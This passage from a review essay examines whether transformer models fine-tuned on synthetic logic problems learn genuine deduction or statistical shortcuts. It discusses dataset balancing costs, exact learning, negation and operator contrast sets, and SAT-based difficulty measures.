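The 2022 version of the paper reports experiments only with BERT, and the version Zhang and colleagues published at the IJCAI conference in 2023 adds T5. T5 was nearly perfect on the distribution it was trained on but failed badly on the others. It generalised better after training on data with balanced rule counts.

The main text gives no scores for these results, so it doesn't show whether T5's drop was as large as BERT's. But the results do show that the problem isn't limited to encoder-only models, as one would expect, since T5 also learns only from the label.

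### The cost of balancing

Balancing a feature takes a lot of work when the feature predicts the label well. Suppose we want a balanced dataset of N problems. Let s be the share of problems with a given feature value, such as 80 rules, and let p be the fraction of those problems with the more common label.

The balanced dataset needs sN problems with this value, and half of them, sN/2, must have the rarer label. If we generate kN problems in total, about ksN will have the value, and about ksN(1 − p) of those will have the rarer label. To have enough of them, we need

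ksN(1 − p) ≥ sN/2, which means k ≥ 1/(2(1 − p)).

The share s cancels out, so k depends only on p, and a rare value requires no more extra problems than a common one with the same p. If p is 0.5, the value doesn't help predict the label and k is 1, so we need no extra problems. If p is 0.99, we have to generate 50 times as many problems as we keep.

Zhang and colleagues calculated k for three sets of feature values in the Rule-Priority data, and the formula gives the same results apart from rounding.

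| Feature values | p | k from the formula | k in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 0.975 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

These figures are lower bounds for a dataset, because k has to be large enough to balance the feature value that predicts the label best. For the number of rules alone, Zhang and colleagues estimate that balancing up to 110 rules instead of 80 would require over 100 times as many problems. By the formula, for at least one number of rules, over 99.5% of the problems have the same label.

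### Is it infeasible to remove all the features?

Zhang and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from the figures in the table when they call removing many features together computationally infeasible. Generating 5.6 million problems took 20 hours on a 40-core processor, so generating 55.6 times the original data would take about 111 hours, or less than five days.

The number of combinations is a more serious obstacle. There can be up to 30 facts and 120 rules, so if we divide the branching factor into 20 ranges, the three features have 72,000 combinations. The original data contained 560,000 problems, or about eight per combination. Adding a fourth feature with 20 possible values would create more combinations than there are problems.

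But the derivation assumes that a program generates problems at random and then throws most of them away. Other methods balance the labels with less computation.

One alternative is to use each theory twice, once with a query that it proves and once with a query that it doesn't. In the earlier example, the queries could be "Alice is funny" and "Alice is dull". Both problems have the same facts and rules, so a model can't tell them apart by the number of rules, the number of facts, the branching factor or any other feature of the theory alone. This balances all such features at once, without generating 55 times as much data. However, it excludes theories that prove every adjective, and finding two queries with the same reasoning depth would take some extra work.

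Clark and colleagues had already done something similar in RuleTaker, where the program drew True and False queries from the same theory, so the number of rules is unlikely to explain RuleTaker's high scores. Sanyal and colleagues used negation to control the proportions of True and False for each theory in RobustLR. They controlled the proportion of Unknown by generating more theories than they needed and discarding those with a very uneven mix of labels.

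Another way is to change a single fact. If we replace "Alice is calm" with "Alice is angry" in the example, "Alice is funny" changes from True to False, but all three features stay the same. Vompa and Tammet added very similar pairs to their training data for the same purpose. Changing a single fact works less well for theories with many rules, because a query may have so many proofs that no single change removes them all.

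Neither method removes features that depend on both the theory and the query, such as the number of rules that conclude the query's adjective. An adjective with five such rules is more likely to be provable than an adjective with one, just as a theory with more rules tends to prove more. A program could match the two queries on this number too, but then a model might use how many of those rules' conditions appear among the facts, and so on.

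If we keep adding features, they will eventually describe the problem fully enough to determine its answer. Then p is 1, and no amount of data is enough to remove every statistical feature. Removing them all may be unnecessary, though, because a model has less reason to rely on features that are weak or as hard to compute as the proof itself. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that filtering random problems is an inefficient way to get problems with only such features, but they don't show that a better generator would fail.

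### The argument for exact learning

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that the underlying problem is the goal of training. Statistical learning aims for a low average error on problems from some distribution. They think reliable deduction requires exact learning (a term from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s), which means answering every possible input correctly.

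If h(x) is the correct answer to problem x and f(x) is the model's answer, the goal of statistical learning is to make the probability that f(x) ≠ h(x) small when x comes from a given distribution. Exact learning requires f(x) = h(x) for all x, which is the same as requiring a perfect score on every distribution, since a distribution could consist only of problems the model gets wrong.

György and colleagues prove that a random sample can be large enough for a very low average error but far too small for exact learning. Suppose two rules disagree on a fraction ε of inputs. If the training data contain none of those inputs, the data fit both rules equally well, so no learner can tell which is correct. With fewer than 1/(2ε) examples, every learner has at least a 25% chance of failing on at least one of the two rules.

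Their main example compares two binary numbers with m digits each. One rule answers yes if the first number is greater than or equal to the second, and the other answers yes only if it is greater. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 1/2ᵐ if the numbers are random. For numbers with 50 digits, the theorem's limit is 2⁴⁹ examples, or about 560 trillion. Yet a model that learned the wrong rule would get fewer than one in a quadrillion random inputs wrong.

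A learner with a built-in preference for the correct rule wouldn't have to succeed with both, but many learners can't have such a preference because they treat their inputs and labels symmetrically. If we swap the two numbers and reverse all the answers, "greater than or equal" becomes "greater than". A learner with both symmetries is therefore equally likely to fail with either rule. György and colleagues show that simple neural networks have these symmetries, and say that a similar result applies to transformers.

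### What can be said against it

The theorem does not explain why BERT failed on SimpleLogic. BERT got 4.5% of the depth-6 Rule-Priority problems wrong, so the method it learned disagreed with forward chaining even on that part of its own training distribution. If ε is 0.045, the theorem's limit is only 11 examples, and Zhang and colleagues generated 80,000 problems at that depth. The training data therefore contained plenty of evidence against that method, but BERT didn't learn a better one.

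Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, gives another reason to suspect the training process. In his 2024 slides, he reports that a model that starts with the hand-set parameters, which solve the problems perfectly, unlearns the algorithm when trained further. He presented this result as a preview and wrote that the researchers did not understand it.

György and colleagues suggest that the loss function may be responsible. The usual loss, −log p(y | x), never reaches zero. A model that already answers every problem correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, and the parameters that make it most confident on the training data may not give the right answer everywhere. They demonstrate this with simple linear classifiers, so it is only a possible explanation for BERT.

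Exact learning is also a much stricter standard than learning to infer. Someone who understands forward chaining may still overlook a rule in a list of 120. György and colleagues define a "statistical shortcut" by the size of a learner's error, and under exact learning a single wrong answer counts as complete failure. A model that performs inference on nearly every problem but makes one rare mistake would therefore still count as using a shortcut, so failing to learn exactly is not evidence that a model relies on surface cues.

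György and colleagues also consider the objection that existing methods are already working and may eventually remove all the mistakes that matter. Some of the failures they cite are old, such as GPT-4's 0.6% success rate on a set of travel-planning problems. GPT-5's near-perfect score on Roy and colleagues' SimpleLogic problems also supports the objection. György and colleagues answer that even very rare errors can be unacceptable if AI systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. That is a good reason to want exact learning, but it doesn't show that ordinary training can't produce it.

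They acknowledge that exact learning would be very hard to verify. A perfect test score would not be enough, because nobody can test a model on 10³⁶⁰ problems, and methods for proving that a large neural network is always correct don't yet exist. But they argue that exact learning can still be a useful goal for designing training methods, even if we can't confirm that a model has achieved it.

Their results suggest that better training data could help a lot. For a linear classifier with d inputs, they prove that some set of at most 2d + 2 examples is enough for one standard method to learn the correct rule exactly. Comparing two 50-digit numbers involves 100 inputs, so 202 well-chosen examples could replace hundreds of trillions of random ones. They also repeated the Rule-Priority and Label-Priority tests with a decoder-only model, which came close to exactness when it learned to write out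 its steps.

Other researchers have found that models can learn a general procedure through ordinary training methods. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that gradient descent can reduce the loss to zero for a one-layer transformer that works through a tree one step at a time, and that the resulting model performs the intended reasoning. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained by reinforcement learning on chains of up to four steps solved every test problem, including some that needed 11 steps, and the researchers confirmed that it was following the chain.

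These results are evidence against the idea that exact learning requires a completely different approach to training. But both tasks are much simpler than SimpleLogic, and both models produce their reasoning one step at a time, unlike a T5 that outputs only the answer.

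## Do models understand "not", "and" and "or"?

Balancing the number of rules removes one cue, but it doesn't show whether a model reads the rules correctly. The words "not", "and" and "or", which logicians call operators, are a good way to test this. Replacing "or" with "and" in a rule can change the answer, even though the number of facts and rules stays the same and the wording barely changes.

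### Contrast sets and logical paraphrases

A contrast set is a group of questions that differ by a minimal edit, which usually changes the correct label. A logical paraphrase rewrites a rule in an equivalent form, so the label stays the same. Sanyal and colleagues built RobustLR from both. In their example, the only fact is "Charlie is tall" and the query is "Erin is kind".

| Rule | Label | Reason |
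|---|---|---|
| Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall. | True | The fact meets the condition. |
| Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall and round. | Unknown | Nothing settles whether Charlie is round. |
| Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall or round. | True | One of the two conditions is enough. |
| If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall. | True | If Erin were not kind, Charlie would not be tall. |

The last rule is the contrapositive of the original. "If p, then q" and "if not q, then not p" are equivalent in classical logic.

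To make the contrast sets for "and" and "or", the researchers took a rule the proof needs and added a condition found nowhere else in the theory. In some versions they also added this condition or its negation to the facts, and in others they put "not" into the rule's conclusion. For the "not" set, they kept the number of conditions the same and negated the condition, the conclusion or both. Three more sets contain logical paraphrases. Each of the six sets has 20,000 questions.

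The scores are weighted F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. For each label, precision P is the share of the model's answers with that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of questions whose correct label it is that the model gets right. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Sanyal and colleagues averaged F1 over the labels for each theory together with its edited versions, giving common labels more weight. They then averaged the results over all theories.

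The models in the table had trained on 50,000 questions that used all three operators.

| | In-distribution | "And" set | "Or" set | "Not" set | Average of the three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| T5-Large | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| T5-3B | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| T5-11B | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| People | – | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

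T5-Large fell from 0.99 to 0.46, so it had not learned how the operators work in general. The larger T5 models did better but still scored far below people. The human scores are only a rough guide, since they come from three computer science graduate students who labelled 30 theories from each set.

### The models rarely answer Unknown

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that negation is the hardest operator, but their breakdown by label suggests a different explanation: T5-Large almost always gave a definite answer, even when the edit had broken the proof. On the three contrast sets, it scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on questions whose answer is True or False, but between 0.07 and 0.14 on those whose answer is Unknown.

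The edits differ in how often they make the answer Unknown, and T5-Large's scores follow this closely.

| Operators in the edit | Share of edits with the answer Unknown | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|
| "Or" | 0 | 0.84 |
| "Or" with "not" | 1/2 | 0.48 |
| "And" | 1/2 | 0.34 |
| "Not" | 2/3 | 0.30 |
| "And" with "not" | 3/4 | 0.24 |

Negation might still be harder than the other operators, but these scores can't show that because the edits with "not" also have more Unknown answers. For the same reason, the high score for "or" doesn't show that T5 understands "or". Adding "or round" to a condition that already holds never changes the answer, so a model could ignore the addition and still answer correctly.

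The mistakes look like those of a model that chains rules together but mishandles their conditions. Suppose it applies a rule as soon as the theory establishes that any one adjective in the rule's conditions is true or false. It would treat "tall and round" like "tall or round", and "not tall" like "tall". If it still took "not" into account in conclusions and queries, it would score 0.26 on the "and" set, 0.60 on the "or" set and 0.33 on the "not" set. T5-Large's scores of 0.37, 0.61 and 0.40 are only a little higher.

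The way the researchers generated the training questions may have encouraged this. They used a version of Label-Priority sampling in which all of a rule's conditions have the same label. By their description, when a rule has two conditions, the theory proves both or neither, so "and" and "or" always lead to the same answer. A rule with the condition "Charlie is not tall" also never appears in a theory that proves Charlie is tall, so a model can ignore "not" in conditions without making a mistake.

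If the description is complete, the models could fit the training data without learning the distinctions that the contrast sets test. The low scores are then good evidence that T5 did not apply knowledge of these distinctions from pretraining, but poor evidence that fine-tuning can't teach them. Testing whether it can would require training T5 on theories in which only one of two conditions holds.

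### Contrapositives and forward chaining

On the contrapositive questions, T5-Large scored 0.77 and people scored 0.81. This gap is much smaller than on the contrast sets, and it could be due to chance because the human sample had only 30 theories.

The scores also make both T5 and the students look better at contrapositives than they probably were. Each score combines an original question with its contrapositive, which has the same label. If a model gets only the original right, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. A model that got every original right and every contrapositive wrong would therefore also score 0.67 overall. Since T5-Large got nearly all of the originals right, its score of 0.77 means it solved only about 30% of the contrapositives.

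That is about what we would expect from a model that has learned forward chaining perfectly, since forward chaining can't use the contrapositive to prove that Erin is kind. Such a model would answer Unknown to most of the rewritten questions, which is correct only when the original answer is also Unknown. If the three labels are equally common, the model would score (2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/3, or about 0.78.

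T5-Large's scores by label fit this pattern fairly well, at 0.72 for True, 0.73 for False and 0.85 for Unknown. These scores don't prove that the model was forward chaining, and the results on the contrast sets are strong evidence that it had not learned to do so reliably. Sanyal and colleagues attribute the low scores to the two negations in each rewritten rule, but their test can't separate that explanation from the limits of forward chaining.

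The other two kinds of paraphrase are much closer to the training data. One merges two rules with the same condition into one rule with "and" in its conclusion, and the other merges two rules with the same conclusion into one rule with "or" in its condition. T5-Large scored 0.93 and 0.98 on these. T5-11B scored 0.76 and 0.97, so greater size did not help with paraphrases as it did with contrast sets. However, T5-11B trained for only two epochs (passes through the training data).

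### The control without Unknown

Sanyal and colleagues had already balanced their sampling to exclude statistical features. As a stricter control, they removed all the Unknown questions from the training data, which left each theory with equal numbers of True and False queries. When they trained RoBERTa-Large on this reduced set and tested it on contrast sets without Unknown questions, its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.83.

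This result mainly reflects a change in the test, which leaves out the questions in which "and" or a negated condition stops a rule from applying. Those questions had exposed the problem. The result is not evidence that RoBERTa understood the operators better, because the original model had already scored between 0.76 and 0.93 on the True and False questions in the contrast sets. The control is therefore compatible with the claim that models misread operators, and it shows that the misreading causes errors mostly when the right answer is Unknown.

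The remaining errors are evidence that statistical features do not explain everything. RoBERTa scored near-perfectly on in-distribution questions but only 0.83 on the contrast sets, even though the balanced queries ruled out every feature of the theory alone as the cause.

Cues that connect the theory to the query can still survive in the training set, so Sanyal and colleagues go too far when they write that it leaves no room for spurious statistical features. The control itself creates a very good cue. Every query is now either provable or the negation of something provable, so a model only has to find the fact or conclusion about the same thing as the query and compare the two. The answer is True if both contain "not" or neither does, and False otherwise. This works on the training questions, as the researchers describe them, and on all the remaining contrast questions, without checking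 whether a rule's conditions hold.

RoBERTa would have scored 1.00 if it had followed this shortcut consistently. Its score of 0.83 suggests that it learned something less reliable than either the shortcut or the logic.

### LogicNLI and the difficulty of "not"

*Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) tests each operator separately. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, none of which is a text-to-text model, on 16,000 computer-generated questions that people had edited to make the English more natural. The test set for each operator had 1,500 questions, split equally among the three usual labels, so guessing would give 33.3%.

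| | "And" | "Or" | "Not" | "If … then" | "All" | "Some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.9 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 82.1 | 94.7 | 68.5 | 87.1 | 80.5 | 99.3 |
| XLNet | 78.0 | 90.6 | 66.2 | 81.2 | 75.0 | 98.3 |
| People | 88.9 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | 96.0 | 88.0 |

This is better evidence than RobustLR that negation is a particular problem, because every set has the same mix of labels. RoBERTa and XLNet did worst on "not", while BERT did slightly worse on "and" than on "not". Length doesn't explain the trouble with "not", since the negation questions were shorter on average than those for "and" or "or". The human scores are generous, because Tian and colleagues counted a question as correct if any student got it right.

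LogicNLI has a fourth label, Paradox, for cases where the premises prove both a statement and its negation. A model that finds a proof of the statement therefore still has to check for a proof of its negation. To test whether this changes what models learn, Tian and colleagues took six-step questions that a model had answered correctly and asked it about each intermediate conclusion. RoBERTa got every intermediate conclusion right for 53.1% of these questions when its training included Paradox, and for 0.9% when it did not.

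The model trained without Paradox was more accurate on its own test set than the model trained with Paradox was on its own, at 80.7% compared with 68.3%. As in the ProofWriter experiments, a model's score on final answers was a poor guide to whether it could confirm the steps. Part of the difference may be due to the number of facts and rules, since the questions with Paradox had 24 instead of 15.

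### Ignoring "not" or treating it as a contradiction

A model can mishandle negation by ignoring "not" or by treating it as a cue for contradiction. Fine-tuning on SNLI could teach the second habit, because words such as "nobody" appear mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premises. The following four questions distinguish both habits from correct reasoning.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct | Ignoring "not" | "Not" as a cue for contradiction |
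|---|---|---|---|---|
| John visited Paris. | John visited Paris. | True | True | True |
| John visited Paris. | John did not visit Paris. | False | True | False |
| John did not visit Paris. | John visited Paris. | False | True | False |
| John did not visit Paris. | John did not visit Paris. | True | True | False |

The cue for contradiction gets three of the four right, so a test needs questions in which both sentences contain "not". A model that ignores "not" gets only two right, but it would do very well on a dataset with few negated hypotheses.

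*It is not True that Transformers are Inductive Learners* (Sullivan, 2024) reports the first habit. The paper studies external negation, in which a prefix such as "It is not true that" negates a whole sentence. Adding the prefix to a hypothesis should turn entailment into contradiction and vice versa, and leave neutral unchanged. Encoder and encoder-decoder models fine-tuned on natural language inference instead answered as if the prefix were not there.

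Sullivan then tried to teach the models the law of the excluded middle, under which either a statement or its negation must be true. Several failed to learn how it applies to even one prefix, despite extensive further fine-tuning. Others learned this but could not generalize it to similar prefixes.

The failure to generalise is stronger evidence of a shortcut than ignoring the prefix, which may only mean that the model saw too few examples. A model that handles one prefix but fails on another with the same meaning has probably learned to respond to particular words, much as BERT learned to link the passive form to a label after extra training on HANS-like examples. Sullivan takes the results as a sign that transformers may be unable to learn the logical role of negation from examples, but newer results make that conclusion hard to defend.

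### A model that compares negations

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight decoder-only models on questions like the four in the table, without fine-tuning them. Qwen3-8B got essentially all of them right, including those with "not" in both sentences. It was also 98.9% accurate when the premise and hypothesis described different events and the answer was Unknown.

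In another test, only one of each question's three premises was about the same event as the hypothesis. Adding or removing "not" in that premise shifted Qwen's preference between True and False 37 times as much as the same change in an irrelevant premise. So the model wasn't just reacting to a negation somewhere in the question.

Qwen also scored 99.8% with each of six ways of expressing negation, including "never", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". The last closely resembles the prefixes that Sullivan's models ignored, and "failed to" contains no negation word.

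Doan and colleagues then looked for the process behind these answers. They replaced part of Qwen's internal state with the corresponding part from another question and checked whether the answer changed as they had predicted. When they transferred information about whether the premise and hypothesis agree in polarity (both affirmative or both negated), the answer changed as predicted in over 99% of cases. This result is not conclusive, because when the two sentences describe the same event, they agree in polarity exactly when the answer is True. The researchers acknowledge that they may have transferred the model's decision instead.

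Their results for the separate polarities are more informative. They got the predicted answer in at least 88% of cases when they transferred only the hypothesis's polarity, and in at least 70% when they transferred only the premise's. In some of these tests, the source question had a different answer from the predicted one, so copying its decision would not have produced the predicted answer. This is decent evidence that Qwen represents the two polarities separately before it compares them.

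The result doesn't extend to all models or all text. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B scored about 50% on the same simple questions because they answered True almost every time. This may have been a problem with the answer format rather than with negation, since they almost never answered Unknown either. On natural sentences from MNLI, Qwen answered 80.2% of the questions correctly, but it got all four versions right for only 54.8% of the premise-hypothesis pairs.

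### Stacked negations and unusual wording

Commercial models now handle a single "not" well, but some still have trouble with several negations at once. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 short logic questions and four reworded versions of each, then tested several models on them in April 2026 without fine-tuning. The table shows how often each model got both the original and the reworded question right.

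| Change to the question | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| "Not (p and q)" to "not p or not q", or similar | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "Not" added, which reverses the answer | 94.6 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Double negation | 84.6 | 93.1 | 98.0 |
| Contrapositive | 72.4 | 93.8 | 98.6 |

The perfect scores in the second row suggest that models can handle "and" and "or", though only 50 questions had this change. Rewording in general can't explain GPT-5.4-mini's difficulties with double negation and contrapositives, since it scored well on the passive voice. However, its 72.4% on contrapositives may not measure contraposition alone. For the question "Is it true that cats are mammals?", the version that Gu and Chen call contrapositive asks whether a claim that cats are not mammals would be incorrect, which is closer to double negation.

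The wording of a negated question can matter even more. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models, most of them open-weight, about sentences with words like "probably" and "might". Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" and questions beginning "Is it not correct that".

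A model that used only the literal meaning would answer both questions the same way. But as Hasan and colleagues point out, "Is it not correct that she left?" often invites the listener, in ordinary English, to agree that she did. Some of the models' errors on such questions could therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Many of the models were also strongly biased toward answering Yes or No, whatever the question. The researchers therefore scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose answer was Yes or on those whose answer was No, whichever was lower, so a model that always answers Yes gets 0. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance. The bias also appeared in questions without negation, so a low score alone is not evidence that a model misunderstands "not".

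### Premises that contradict each other

Recent tests also found that models rarely detect when a theory contains both a statement and its negation. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) reports that BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama handled rewording well when it preserved the meaning, but their accuracy fell to zero when the premises explicitly contradicted each other. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found a similar pattern in sixteen open-weight models. Most could follow chains of up to 128 simple rules, but those trained mainly to follow instructions almost never detected inconsistent premises. They usually gave the answer at the end of the chain as if the premises were consistent. Models trained to reason detected inconsistencies more often, but still not reliably.

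This is a weakness if the aim is to check whether a set of premises is consistent, but it is weaker evidence about inference. In classical logic, contradictory premises prove every statement, including the one at the end of the chain, and plain forward chaining would derive that statement without checking for a conflict. A model has to learn separately to look for contradictions and report them, which the Paradox questions in LogicNLI were designed to teach.

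## Do models trained on easy problems solve hard ones?

We can restate any question about what follows from a theory as a question about contradiction, so detecting contradictions is useful for more than spotting bad premises. Restating questions this way also lets researchers measure how hard a logic problem is and check whether a model's training questions included hard ones.

### Satisfiability and entailment

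A set of sentences is satisfiable if they can all be true together, and unsatisfiable otherwise. A theory proves a query exactly when adding the query's negation makes the theory unsatisfiable. So for a satisfiable theory, the label is True if adding the query's negation makes the theory unsatisfiable, False if adding the query itself does, and Unknown if neither does.

A theory might have three rules: "If Anna is kind then she is quiet. If Anna is quiet then she is not kind. If Anna is not kind then she is tall." To test whether it proves "Anna is tall", we add "Anna is not tall". Anna must then be kind, because otherwise she would be tall. But if she is kind she is quiet, and if she is quiet she is not kind, which is a contradiction. The theory therefore proves that Anna is tall. Forward chaining would return Unknown, because the theory contains no facts to start from.

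If we replace "Anna is not tall" with the rule "If Anna is tall then she is kind", the set again has no facts, so we have to guess. If Anna is kind, she is quiet and therefore not kind. If she is not kind, she is tall and therefore kind. Both guesses fail, so the four rules are unsatisfiable. SAT solvers, the programs that decide such problems, work in much the same way. They guess whether a basic statement (a variable) is true, follow the consequences, and go back when they reach a contradiction. The number of guesses (called decisions) and contradictions (called conflicts) is a rough measure of a problem's difficulty.

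### Why most random problems are easy

In 3-SAT, the standard version of the problem, every sentence (called a clause) joins three statements with "or". Many rules fit this form. "If Anna is kind and quiet, then she is tall" means that Anna is not kind, or not quiet, or tall.

With n variables, there are 2ⁿ ways to make them true or false. A random clause rules out one eighth of these assignments, so m random clauses leave an average of

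2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

assignments that satisfy all of them. With 10 variables, this average is 71 for 20 clauses, 3.3 for 43 clauses and 0.02 for 80 clauses. At most 2.4% of the problems with 80 clauses can then be satisfiable, so a model that just counted the clauses and answered "unsatisfiable" would be right more than 97% of the time. This is the same kind of cue as the number of rules in SimpleLogic.

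For large problems, the change is abrupt. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) gives the critical ratio of clauses to variables as about 4.27, where half of random problems are satisfiable. Solvers take the longest near this ratio. With few clauses, almost any sequence of guesses leads to a solution, and with many clauses, contradictions turn up quickly. In between, a solver has to search. Problems near the critical ratio are better test questions because they usually need more reasoning and because counting clauses doesn't reveal the answer.

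### RuleTaker has few hard problems

In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2022) converted RuleTaker questions into satisfiability problems and ran a solver on them. The median question required no decisions and produced no conflicts, so the solver only had to follow the consequences of what the question stated. RuleTaker's language can express very hard problems, but its generator rarely produces them.

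They then generated hard 3-SAT problems and wrote them in RuleTaker's language. They used only 5 to 7 variables so that the problems would be about as long as the originals. T5-large, fine-tuned on the open-world version of RuleTaker, scored 97.5% on ordinary RuleTaker questions and 57.7% on the hard set, where chance is 50%. RoBERTa fell from 98.7% to 59.6%. The hard problems were small, with at most 128 possible assignments each.

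These scores are strong evidence that the models could not handle everything RuleTaker's language can express, but weaker evidence that they learned a shortcut, because forward chaining alone can't solve problems that need a search.

The training data rarely required T5 to learn anything beyond forward chaining. Richardson and Sabharwal compared the open-world labels, which RuleTaker's own procedure produced, with those from a solver that uses full classical logic. Only about 1% differed, and they attribute those differences to errors in the dataset.

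### T5 can learn from hard problems

T5 did much better when it trained on hard problems. Richardson and Sabharwal made two datasets, mostly from problems near the critical ratio, and trained T5-large to output whether each set of sentences was satisfiable.

One dataset uses rules about food, such as "If carrot and not steak then apples". The model has to decide whether any recipe could obey all the rules. The problems have 5 to 12 variables, and the solver hit four conflicts on the median problem. T5 got 93.4% of the test problems right. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach T5 more than forward chaining, which can't start here because the problems contain no plain facts. T5 may still have used statistical features other than the number of rules, such as how often each food appears with and without "not".

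The other dataset has rules about jobs, such as "Every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker", and statements about named people, such as "John is a doctor or a philosopher or not a baker". Each combination of a person and a job counts as a variable, and the problems have 16 to 70 variables. T5 scored 94.7% overall and 92.9% on problems with 60 to 70 variables.

These problems are easier than their many variables make them look, because none of the sentence patterns connects two people. A problem with ten people and seven jobs amounts to ten separate problems with seven variables each. T5 still had to apply the same general rules to every person, and Richardson and Sabharwal take the result as a sign that the model had learned how general rules relate to individual cases.

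T5 was trained on three samples of 10-variable food problems to measure the effect of the training problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on problems with 5 to 10 variables.

| Training problems | Easy test problems | Hard test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the critical ratio ("biased") | 88.4 | 77.1 |
| From a wide range of ratios ("naive") | 89.7 | 78.7 |
| Near the critical ratio ("hard") | 92.4 | 86.4 |

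Models trained on easy problems solved many hard ones of similar size, but training on hard problems worked better, even for the easy test problems. Naive sampling was hardly better than training on easy problems alone, probably because it produces mostly easy problems.

Some of T5's success also depended on training it first on 60,000 simpler problems with two statements per clause. Richardson and Sabharwal found this step indispensable for stable and efficient training.

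### Problems larger than those in training

Richardson and Sabharwal also tested T5 on food problems with up to 50 variables. The table compares a model trained only on 5-variable problems with one trained on more data covering 5 to 12 variables. Each cell gives the percentages of easy and hard problems answered correctly.

| Variables in the test problem | Trained on 5 variables (easy / hard) | Trained on 5 to 12 variables (easy / hard) |
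|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5 / 95.9 | 98.6 / 98.1 |
| 8 | 89.0 / 83.8 | 96.0 / 93.6 |
| 12 | 61.5 / 67.4 | 85.0 / 88.5 |
| 20 | 65.6 / 60.3 | 86.5 / 80.7 |
| 30 | 59.7 / 53.5 | 84.9 / 72.7 |
| 40 | 50.8 / 50.2 | 69.8 / 61.4 |
| 50 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 59.1 / 51.8 |

The model trained on problems with 5 to 12 variables generalised fairly well to problems with 30. It got 72.7% of the hard 30-variable problems right, even though each has over a billion possible assignments, compared with 4,096 for a 12-variable problem. Its 84.9% on the easy ones is less impressive, because the ratio of clauses to variables is a good cue for those. On hard problems with 50 variables, its accuracy was close to chance.

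Richardson and Sabharwal conclude that the models were far from learning a robust algorithm for deduction. That seems right, but we can't tell from the scores what went wrong. Text length is one possible cause. A hard problem with 50 variables has over 200 rules, compared with about 50 for 12 variables, and T5 was pretrained on texts of at most 512 word pieces. The model trained on 5-variable problems scored exactly 50.0% on both kinds of 50-variable problem, which suggests that it gave them all the same answer. It could have failed to process such long texts, or it could have used the large number of rules as a sign of contradiction.

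### Hard contradictions and easy ones

Schlegel and colleagues asked a similar question about five fragments of English, which are sets of sentence patterns with a precise logical meaning. The simplest fragment has sentences such as "Every artist is a beekeeper" and "Some non-artist is not a carpenter". Others add verbs ("Every artist chases some beekeeper") or relative clauses ("Every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter"). They fine-tuned RoBERTa, XLNet and Electra, which are encoder models rather than text-to-text models, to decide whether 15 to 30 such sentences were satisfiable (could all be true at once). The test problems used different nouns and verbs from the training problems, so the models could not rely on particular words.

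Average accuracy on random problems ranged from 74% to 94%, depending on the fragment. On problems with 30 to 40 sentences, it stayed about the same in most fragments but fell from 76% to 64% in the simplest one. However, the larger problems required hardly any more reasoning, because the extra sentences were mostly irrelevant. On average, a contradiction involved 3.50 sentences in problems with 15 to 30 sentences and 3.58 in problems with 30 to 45.

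Schlegel and colleagues therefore measured a contradiction's difficulty by the length of the proof that a theorem prover found for it. They trained some models on random contradictions, many of them easy, and others only on contradictions with proofs of at least 22 lines. Both groups also trained on random satisfiable problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five fragments and three models.

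| Contradictions in training | Satisfiable problems | Contradictions with proofs of up to 12 lines | Contradictions with proofs of 42 lines or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70 | 93 | 68 |
| Long proofs only | 67 | 59 | 92 |

Models trained on random contradictions did about 25 points worse on long proofs than on short ones. This drop could mean that the models learned a shortcut, or that they learned a sound procedure but could not carry out enough steps.

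Limited capacity does not so easily explain why models trained on long proofs did 33 points worse on short ones. In one fragment, they recognised only a third of the easy contradictions. A model that can follow a long proof has more than enough capacity for a short one, so these models had probably learned to recognise features of the hard training problems instead of learning to follow proofs. The theorem prover does not always find the shortest proof, so some of the "hard" contradictions may have been easier than they looked. But that would not explain the failures on the easy ones, which definitely have short proofs.

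By contrast, training T5 on hard problems also helped it with easy ones, probably because the two experiments define "hard" differently. Richardson and Sabharwal selected problems by their ratio of clauses to variables, which still leaves some that are easy to refute. Schlegel and colleagues removed all contradictions with short proofs, so their training data contained no easy ones.

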